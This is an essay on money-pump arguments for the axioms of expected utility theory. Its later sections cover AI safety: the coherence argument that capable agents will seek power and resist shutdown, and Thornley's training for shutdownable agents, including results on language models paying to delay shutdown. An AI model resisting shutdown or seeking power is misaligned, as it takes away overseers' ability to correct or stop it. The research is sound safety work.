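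Defenders of the Fine-Grained Approach accept that point and include the plan in the description of the outcomes. At node 3, she chooses between "A, having kept to the plan" and "C, having abandoned it". She can prefer the first, and so keep to the plan without acting against a preference, even though she would prefer C to A if no plan were involved.

Gustafsson answers that it is irrational to care about a plan for its own sake. Following Broome, he holds that merely having decided to do something is no reason to do it. Any reasons the agent had for the plan at node 1 are no longer relevant at node 3. Apart from the plan, she prefers taking C to keeping A, as she did when she made the plan.

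A preference for not being money-pumped helps even less. Once she has refused A−, nothing she does at nodes 2 and 3 can amount to paying for A, so the preference doesn't change her choices there and she would accept B or C as before. It could affect only her choice at node 1, where Gustafsson argues that she should already treat A as unattainable.

Gustafsson claims that an option an agent can no longer have gives her no reason to choose one way or another among those she still has. Decision-Tree Separability can seem to require her to forget the offers she has refused, but he replied in a 2023 online discussion that his objection to sticking to a plan does not depend on how good her memory is.

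Gustafsson thinks the past can matter, but only if it makes a difference to the outcomes. Mark Machina describes a mother who has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. The coin favours Abigail, and the mother now prefers to give her the treat. Machina concludes that a rational person can take into account parts of the decision tree that are no longer reachable. Gustafsson instead argues that the mother cares about fairness, and that Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from Abigail getting it unfairly.

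A defender of the Fine-Grained Approach could reply that if the mother may care about how the treat was allocated, a person might also care about being someone who does what she resolves to do. Gustafsson's argument that her original reasons have lapsed works against someone who kept the plan for those reasons, but it has less force against someone who values constancy itself. In that case, he relies mainly on the judgement that it is not rational to value constancy.

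### Keeping a plan when nothing favours dropping it

Under the Conservative Approach, which Gustafsson traces to a 1995 paper by Rabinowicz, an agent has to keep to her plan only as long as she does not prefer to deviate. This does not help an agent with cyclic preferences, because she prefers to deviate when the exploiter offers C at node 3.

Someone with preferential gaps can avoid exploitation by sticking to a plan. In the Precaution Money Pump, the would-be lawyer or poet can plan to refuse every offer and keep the lawyer's contract, A. If she reaches node 4, she has no preference between A and B−, the poet's contract with a dollar less pay, so she follows her plan and loses nothing.

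To block Gustafsson's argument, however, the approach has to be a requirement of rationality, not just a habit of the agent's. He derived his precaution principle by blaming an agent for giving up A for a choice between A− and B, because Decision-Tree Separability prevented him from blaming her for then taking A−. But suppose she gave up A planning to take B, and then took A−. If rationality requires her to keep to her plan unless she prefers not to, her mistake was taking A−, not giving up A, so she had no need of precaution.

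Gustafsson replies that it is hard to see what would be irrational about abandoning the plan at node 4 and taking B−. When she planned to keep A, she did not prefer A to B−. Presumably her only reason for not planning to take B− was that she could have had B, which is no longer available at node 4. Taking B− makes her earlier refusal of B look irrational, but in his view that doesn't make her choice at node 4 irrational.

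The strength of this reply depends on whether one already thinks that past choices can affect what it is rational to choose now. Suppose two people with the same preferences are choosing between A and B−. One has just refused B, and the other was never offered it. Gustafsson's reasoning shows that both may rationally take B− if only their preferences and options matter. But Decision-Tree Separability is the claim that nothing else in the tree matters, so someone who thinks that having refused B makes a difference can accept his description of node 4 and still disagree with his verdict.

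There is also a case for placing the mistake at node 4. Under Gustafsson's principle, the agent is wrong to refuse B at node 3 even if she goes on to take A, which she likes no less than B. Under the Conservative Approach, she is wrong only if she takes B−, the one case in which she gets a worse version of something she turned down. But the Conservative Approach doesn't rule out taking B− for someone who reaches node 4 without a plan, although she loses the same dollar.

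Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, avoids this gap with a policy of never choosing anything one likes less than an option one has already turned down. Gustafsson replied that this policy is not new, since it is the Conservative Approach. He added that a wish to avoid money pumps cannot by itself justify the policy, because complete preferences would avoid them too. That is correct, but the policy would also avoid them, so the same wish cannot by itself justify complete preferences either. Gustafsson relies on his defence of Decision-Tree Separability to rule out the policy, so his case for Completeness can be no stronger than that defence.

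### Judging a whole series of choices

In replying to resolute choice, Gustafsson mostly considers what the agent has reason to do at a single node. Some critics reject this way of assessing her. Andreou (2023) argues in *Instrumental Rationality Revamped* that rationality sometimes calls for restraint, to keep a person's choices from forming a self-defeating pattern. A standard example is Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who receives money each time he raises the setting on a device that causes him pain. He always prefers the next setting to the current one, yet he prefers the first setting, with no pain and no money, to the last, where he is rich and in agony.

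On Andreou's account, people judge options as good, poor or terrible, as well as ranking them against each other, and a rational series of choices does not end in a lower category than it had to. The self-torturer should therefore stop at some point, even though he would prefer to go one step further. Andreou's *Disorderly Preferences* (2023) defends incomplete preferences in a similar way.

Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, replies that the extra categories may be unnecessary. If rationality can govern a whole series of choices, it can require the agent not to end up with a prospect when another is preferred both to it and to everything it is preferred to. Gustafsson introduces this Uncovered-Choice Rule for people with cyclic preferences who are choosing among three or more prospects. Of the four prospects in the pump, it rules out only A−. Following the rule will sometimes mean choosing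 against a preference between two options. Thoma does not find this strange, because someone with cyclic preferences who picks from A, B and C all at once also has to take something she likes less than an alternative.

In the Upfront Money Pump, this rule requires less willpower than McClennen's plan. The agent has to refuse A− at node 1, but she may then take B at node 2. Refusing A− goes against her preference for A− over B, and Gustafsson's proof by contradiction implies that it is irrational. But the proof assumes that she should act on her preference between the two prospects she expects at each node. Thoma's proposal denies this, so the proof cannot settle whether the refusal is irrational. Decision-Tree Separability cannot settle it either, because at node 1 the whole tree is still ahead of her.

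Thoma also doubts that preferences between options are the ultimate standard of rational choice. People often form these preferences at the end of deliberation, by weighing pain, money and whatever else matters to them, and they can do this badly. Thoma had already argued in her doctoral thesis, *Advice for the Steady* (2017), that money-pump arguments equivocate between two standards, preferences between options and more basic desires. The rule that people should always act on their preferences is plausible if those preferences are the standard. But paying the exploiter seems bad because the agent loses something she desires, and her more basic desires may not support the rule.

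Those desires may also leave room for more than one ranking of the same options. If so, an agent could change her preferences briefly to avoid a loss, then change them back, without admitting that either ranking was faulty. This directly challenges Gustafsson's objection to the Revision Approach. Thoma concludes that the standard requirements bind only people who want their dispositions to choose to stay stable over time and across situations, because such people would not want to escape this way. Gustafsson can reply that preferences, as he defines them, already reflect everything a person cares about, but this does not show that what she cares about always determines a single ranking.

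Rabinowicz instead concludes that acyclic preferences are a safeguard for people who will decide on each offer separately. An agent who could settle all her responses together would be safe from exploitation whatever her preferences, but people often lack the self-control to bind their choices that far into the future.

Rabinowicz does not think such people are irrational. In his 2000 paper, he compares them to a couple with shared property. The wife likes y best, then x, then z, while her husband prefers z to y. If the couple starts with x, an exploiter can trade the wife y for x, then the husband z for y, then the wife x for z, charging a fee each time. The couple ends up with x again and less money, although neither spouse has cyclic preferences and each made only trades they wanted. Rabinowicz sees a person's lack of unity over time in much the same way. He thinks more self-control would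 be good, but that rationality does not demand it.

### Endless offers

Another objection is that money pumps prove too much, because an endless series of offers might exploit even someone with faultless preferences. In the Infinite Money Pump, an agent holds A, and an exploiter keeps offering her a little more money, without end. Each trade looks worth making, since she can stop after any of them and keep what she has gained. But if she accepts every offer, she has to return all the money and pay an additional sum, which leaves her with A− when she could have kept A for free.

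Gustafsson uses backward induction to show that rationality cannot require the agent to accept every offer. If it did, she would foresee at node 1 that she would accept all the later offers. Accepting the first offer would then lead to A−, while refusing it would leave her with A. Accepting it would therefore be irrational, which contradicts the requirement to accept every offer.

Accepting every offer might still be permissible. To exclude this, Gustafsson introduces preventative backward induction, which forbids an option if later choices that are not irrational could make it turn out worse than any outcome an alternative could lead to through such choices. If the agent may accept every offer, then accepting the first could lead to A−, which is worse than the A she gets by refusing. So she may not accept the first offer, which again contradicts the supposition. This rule is more demanding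 than the precautionary one he uses against preferential gaps, because it forbids an option even if the option could also turn out better.

She can't protect herself by always stopping at the first opportunity either. In a variant, the exploiter first asks for a small payment to go away, and she ends up paying more if she refuses but accepts all his later offers. If she stops at once, she pays him the small amount. Gustafsson tentatively suggests that she should act only on a rationale she would still find compelling at later nodes. On this view, she should refuse to pay and then walk away with A.

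She therefore passes up any amount of free money. She might plan to stop after some large number of trades, but Gustafsson argues that once she got there, she would have no reason to care about an arbitrary number and would want to go on. A resolute agent would stop as planned and keep the money. In this case, someone whose preferences satisfy Expected Utility Theory does worse because she cannot stick to a plan. This gives McClennen's side a reason to value resoluteness that is unrelated to defending cyclic or incomplete preferences.

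The reply also limits what Gustafsson can count as evidence of irrationality. Wherever the agent stops, she could have had more, so forgoing a sure benefit cannot in itself be a sign of irrationality; only paying an exploiter can. This rules out arguments like the one in Rabinowicz's centipede, where an agent with cyclic preferences passes up a sure bonus. It also makes the verdict depend heavily on what happens if she refuses every offer. She ends up with a little less money whether she gets A− instead of A or A instead of A+, but Gustafsson's principle condemns only the first, because she could have kept A by walking away.

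## Must advanced AI agents be expected-utility maximizers?

Gustafsson argues that exploitable preferences are irrational. Some writers on AI safety instead use exploitability to predict what advanced AI agents will be like. Their coherence argument has three steps.

1. Coherence theorems show that an agent is liable to follow a dominated strategy unless it acts as an expected-utility maximizer. (A dominated strategy is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about, and better in none.)
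2. Sufficiently advanced AI agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. Sufficiently advanced AI agents will therefore act as expected-utility maximizers.

The argument seems to originate with Steve Omohundro's *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), which tried to derive Expected Utility Theory from an absence of vulnerabilities instead of assuming its axioms. The argument matters because people infer from its conclusion that a capable AI agent, as an expected-utility maximizer, may seek power and resist shutdown, whatever its goal. Power and resources help with almost any goal, and an agent can't pursue its goal once someone has switched it off.

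### The missing theorems

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that there are no coherence theorems. He examined the results people usually cite and found that none supports step 1.

| Result | What it shows | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey | Agents whose preferences satisfy certain axioms act as if maximizing expected utility | They do not mention dominated strategies |
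| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions work like probabilities | It does not mention preferences or dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | Agents whose degrees of belief break certain rules will accept bets that together lose for certain | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
| Complete Class Theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some suitable assignment of probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

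Omohundro's derivation overlooks Completeness, which leads him to mistake acyclicity for transitivity. Gustafsson's book comes closer to establishing step 1, since it argues for every axiom. But Thornley points out that money-pump arguments rest on substantive premises, which a theorem would not need. These arguments also conclude that certain preferences are irrational, which doesn't settle whether AI systems will have them.

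### An agent that remembers what it turned down

Thornley's main target is Completeness. To protect agents with preferential gaps, he proposes that they never choose an option they like less than one they have already turned down. He proves that this policy never requires them to act against a preference.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, and can either take A or move on to a choice between B and C. If it moves on, the policy rules out B. Taking C would then go against a preference only if the agent preferred B to C. But in that case, by transitivity, it would also prefer A to C, so both B and C would be worse than A. An agent that looked ahead would have taken A, so the conflict never arises.

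The proof assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades it will face, and can use backward induction. Thornley defends the last two assumptions by noting that if an agent lacks foresight, its losses don't necessarily mean its preferences are flawed.

In the Precaution Money Pump, the exploiter offers A−, A−− and B in turn, and an agent that refuses them all chooses between A and B−. Thornley's original policy rules out A−− once the agent has refused A−, and B− once it has refused B. It does not rule out accepting A− at the start, when the agent has not yet turned anything down, but nothing compels the agent to do so, because refusing will lead to A or B, and it prefers A− to neither. Thornley later added a forward-looking counterpart, under which an agent never settles for something worse than an option it could still get. That rules out A− as well, so the agent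 keeps the lawyer's contract or gets the poet's, in either case at full pay.

Gustafsson, who regards the policy as a form of the Conservative Approach, denies that rationality requires anyone to follow it. Thornley's argument requires only that an AI could follow it. Even if Gustafsson is right that refused offers give an agent no reason to choose one way or the other, an agent loses nothing by letting them influence its choices. Exploiters could not profit from that kind of irrationality, so competition with them would not remove it.

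Gustafsson's arguments against cycles, reversals of the kind weak Independence forbids, and Allais preferences do not use Completeness, so an AI with preferential gaps would still be exploitable if it had any of these patterns. Thornley therefore goes too far when he suggests that, without Completeness, money pumps fail to establish the other axioms too, although this is true of the full axioms. His proof, however, assumes that strict preferences are transitive, which Gustafsson's pumps do not establish without Completeness.

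### Do the gaps show in behaviour?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent defender of the coherence argument, replied that gaps are easy to exploit. An agent with no preference between two goods has no reason to object when an exploiter swaps them in whichever direction helps complete a pump. For example, the exploiter could swap the lawyer's contract for the poet's, and then the poet's for the lawyer's contract with less pay. Under Thornley's policy, the agent refuses the second swap because it has already given up the lawyer's contract at full pay.

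Yudkowsky also compared an agent with gaps to a rock, which avoids dominated strategies only because it has no preferences. He asked for an example of something powerful that is neither dominated nor describable as an expected-utility maximizer, and for an account of what it would do. Thornley replied that one can describe a rock as indifferent between everything, which would make its preferences complete. His agent, by contrast, prefers A to A− but has no preference between either of them and B. It could, for example, always take A over A−, but only sometimes take B when the alternative is A or A−.

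Lucius Bushnaq, commenting on Thornley's post, objected that decision theory concerns only external behaviour, and that by this standard an agent that sticks to its past choices has complete preferences. That can be true of a single series of choices, but not of everything the agent is disposed to do. Sami Petersen, who has studied such agents formally, imagines one that takes B when it could have had A or A+. An observer might infer that the agent is indifferent between A+ and B, and so predict that it would certainly take B+ if offered A+, B and B+. But if the agent has a gap between the A options and the B options, it might take A+.

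Any behaviour can be described as maximizing expected utility if the observer may also decide what the agent's preferences are about. Thornley's example is an agent that pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If it cares about flavours, it has wasted its money, but if it cares about the sequence of trades, it may have got what it wanted. The philosopher Adam Bales concludes that people learn nothing about an AI's behaviour from the fact that it will act as if maximizing expected utility, unless they also know something about its utility function. Gustafsson limits how preferences can be redescribed by asking which differences rationality allows a person to care about, but predicting an AI's behaviour requires finding out which differences it does care about.

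### Would an agent close its own gaps?

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences has an incentive to get rid of them. They imagine themselves sharing a pizza and swapping it only when both prefer the new topping. Wentworth likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. Lorell likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of those. They may get stuck with mushroom because Wentworth vetoes a swap to anchovy that would have let them trade up to pepperoni.

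The pair can do better by signing a contract in advance in which Wentworth agrees to accept swaps from mushroom to anchovy and Lorell agrees to accept swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy and will get one offer, which is anchovy if they have mushroom and pepperoni if they have anchovy. Without the contract, they are equally likely to end up with mushroom or anchovy. The contract gives them an equal chance of anchovy or pepperoni instead, which both prefer. If one kind of offer is more common than the other, they can randomize who gives up his veto, choosing the probabilities so that they get anchovy as often as they would without the contract. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with gaps like these will tend to make commitments or modify themselves until they act as utility maximizers.

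Thornley replied that the pair lose out because they refuse every swap they don't positively prefer. An agent that knows pepperoni is coming can accept anchovy as a step towards it and still keep the gaps in its preferences. If the agent can't look ahead, it won't know what it missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. Wentworth and Lorell had acknowledged that their traders look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, and suggested that this could be realistic if a designer or a training process shapes a short-sighted agent in advance.

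That makes the argument a prediction about training, but completing an agent's preferences may not help it. Thornley imagines a short-sighted agent that is equally likely to face a situation where settling for A means missing A+ and one where settling for B means missing B+. If it chooses A with probability p, its chance of missing the better version is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is, so training it to always choose A, or always B, would not change that chance. Completing its preferences can help only if some situations are more likely than others.

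Wentworth also doubted that small decision trees were a good guide to the real world, where agents often don't know what trades they will be offered. Petersen's results apply to trees of any finite size and allow for uncertainty. He calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss and it never happens to accept one or pass up a sure gain. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent may follow any plan that its preferences now allow, unless it previously preferred another such plan. Petersen proves that an agent using this rule with backward induction is invulnerable. He assumes only Strong Acyclicity, which Gustafsson can defend without Completeness, so the result does not need Thornley's assumption of transitivity.

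Petersen finds that unexpected options can lead even an invulnerable agent to act as if its preferences were complete. An agent that gave up A+ for B and is then unexpectedly offered A will always keep B, although it has no preference between A and B. But he proves that this effect is limited if the agent's preferences are transitive and its options fall into separate groups and can be compared only within a group. However many surprises such an agent meets, its choice will remain arbitrary among at least as many options as there are groups.

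Wentworth objected that Petersen's rule makes the agent complete its preferences at the start. It picks a plan arbitrarily, and from then on it behaves as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. Petersen replied that picking one of several acceptable plans doesn't reveal a preference. A mule that can't compare hay with water does not come to prefer hay by walking towards it. This is a good argument that the agent still violates Completeness. But Wentworth was worried about shutdown. An agent that arbitrarily picked a plan on which it keeps running might stop people from switching it off. Petersen agreed that his rule alone does not prevent this.

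Thornley also conceded that an agent may have no reason to keep its preferential gaps, even if money pumps do not push it to close them. Agents usually have a reason to protect their preferences, since new ones might lead them to choose things they now disprefer. This reason does not apply to a gap between A and B. If the agent comes to prefer A, it will start choosing A every time, but it has no present objection to choosing A.

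### From possible exploiters to actual ones

Gustafsson holds that preferences are irrational if they are exploitable in even one possible situation. The coherence argument also requires that such situations actually arise and that the losses are large enough for training or competition to remove the preferences that cause them.

Bales accepts that developers and markets will favour competent systems, but he doubts that this selection will make the systems immune to money pumps. To money-pump an AI, someone has to know its preferences, want to exploit them and control the relevant goods. An AI that satisfied the axioms would still be open to more ordinary exploitation, such as fraud or trades with someone better informed.

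Immunity to exploitation also has drawbacks. Conforming exactly to Expected Utility Theory can require an unmanageable amount of computation, and developers could put the same effort into other abilities. Bales observes that successful companies let their boards decide by majority vote, though this can produce cyclic preferences. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board's preferences are cyclic even if no member's are. Companies still use majority voting, presumably because the cycles rarely do them much harm or because voting has other advantages.

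The comparison is only suggestive, since AI systems may face exploiters who are faster and more persistent than anyone who deals with a company board. Bales expects some pressure towards expected-utility maximization, especially in situations that AI systems often meet. That conclusion is much weaker than the coherence argument's, and the strength of the pressure depends on facts about training and markets that money-pump arguments cannot establish.

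### Gaps as a way to keep AI willing to shut down

Thornley wants AI agents to have some gaps in their preferences because these might make them safer. A trajectory is a possible history of an agent up to its shutdown. If an agent with complete preferences is indifferent between a short trajectory and a long one, any improvement to the long one will make the agent prefer it, and the agent may then resist shutdown. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Such an agent has no preference between a shorter trajectory and a longer one, however much the longer one improves.

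The paper adopts Gustafsson's test for telling a gap from indifference, and cites his money pumps against incomplete preferences as a reason to worry that agents will close their gaps. In reply to his case against resolute choice, it says that whether sticking to a plan is irrational matters little for this purpose, so long as an AI can do it. Thornley also defines preference by behaviour alone. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

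With some further conditions, Thornley proves that such an agent will compare gambles by how well they turn out for each possible length, ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose an agent is equally likely to have a short run, scoring 10, or a long run, scoring 20. It could give up one point to make the long run 90% likely. This would raise its expected score from 15 to 18, so an expected-score maximizer would do it. But it would lower the score for both lengths, to 9 and 19, so Thornley's agent would refuse. He notes that these agents will have complete preferences in deployment. This rule for comparing gambles keeps them from resisting shutdown there, and an exploiter would find no gaps in their preferences to use.

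Ordinary training may not produce the gaps in the first place. In the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning, where the agent always knows which state it is in, some best policy always makes the same choice in the same state. An agent that learns such a policy has complete preferences by Thornley's definition, even if nobody ever tries to exploit it. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, therefore use a special reward. The agent plays the same small game repeatedly, without being able to observe or remember which lengths it chose before. In round i, its reward for collecting a coin of value c is

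λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how often it has already chosen the current length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most it could collect in a run of that length. With two lengths and λ = 0.9, an agent that has chosen the long run twice gets 0.9 times the usual reward for choosing it again, but about 1.11 times for choosing the short run. Since it can't remember what it chose, its best policy is to randomize.

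In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested this on more capable agents. The agents collected coins on small grids with a button that delayed shutdown. On new grids, they were 11% or 18% better than conventionally trained agents, depending on the algorithm, at collecting the coins available before the shutdown time they chose.

In June 2026 the team reported results for two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Training lowered Qwen's probability of choosing the longer trajectory from 99.5% to 48.7%. In a harder test, the models faced gambles unlike anything in the training and could pay to make later shutdown more likely. The average probability of paying fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. These are large drops for a short course of training, but an agent that fully satisfied Thornley's condition would never pay.

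In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that such measures are necessary. An agent that cares about human preferences might want to keep running until someone asks it to stop, and then take the request as evidence that continuing would do harm. He also argues that neutrality about length makes agents much less useful. In one of his examples, pressing a button extends the game from two steps to five and lets the agent collect two coins instead of one. A neutral agent would press the button only half the time, no matter how many coins the extra steps made available.

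Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness leaves out this loss, because rewarding the total number of coins would teach agents to prefer longer runs. They cite Thornley's argument that agents that follow his rule for gambles can still be useful in the uncertain conditions of the real world. If the loss persists there, it threatens the gaps in a way that the coherence argument does not cover. A neutral agent loses nothing by its own preferences in choosing the shorter run, and no exploiter gains. But its developer may want the extra coins and could train the gaps away to get them.
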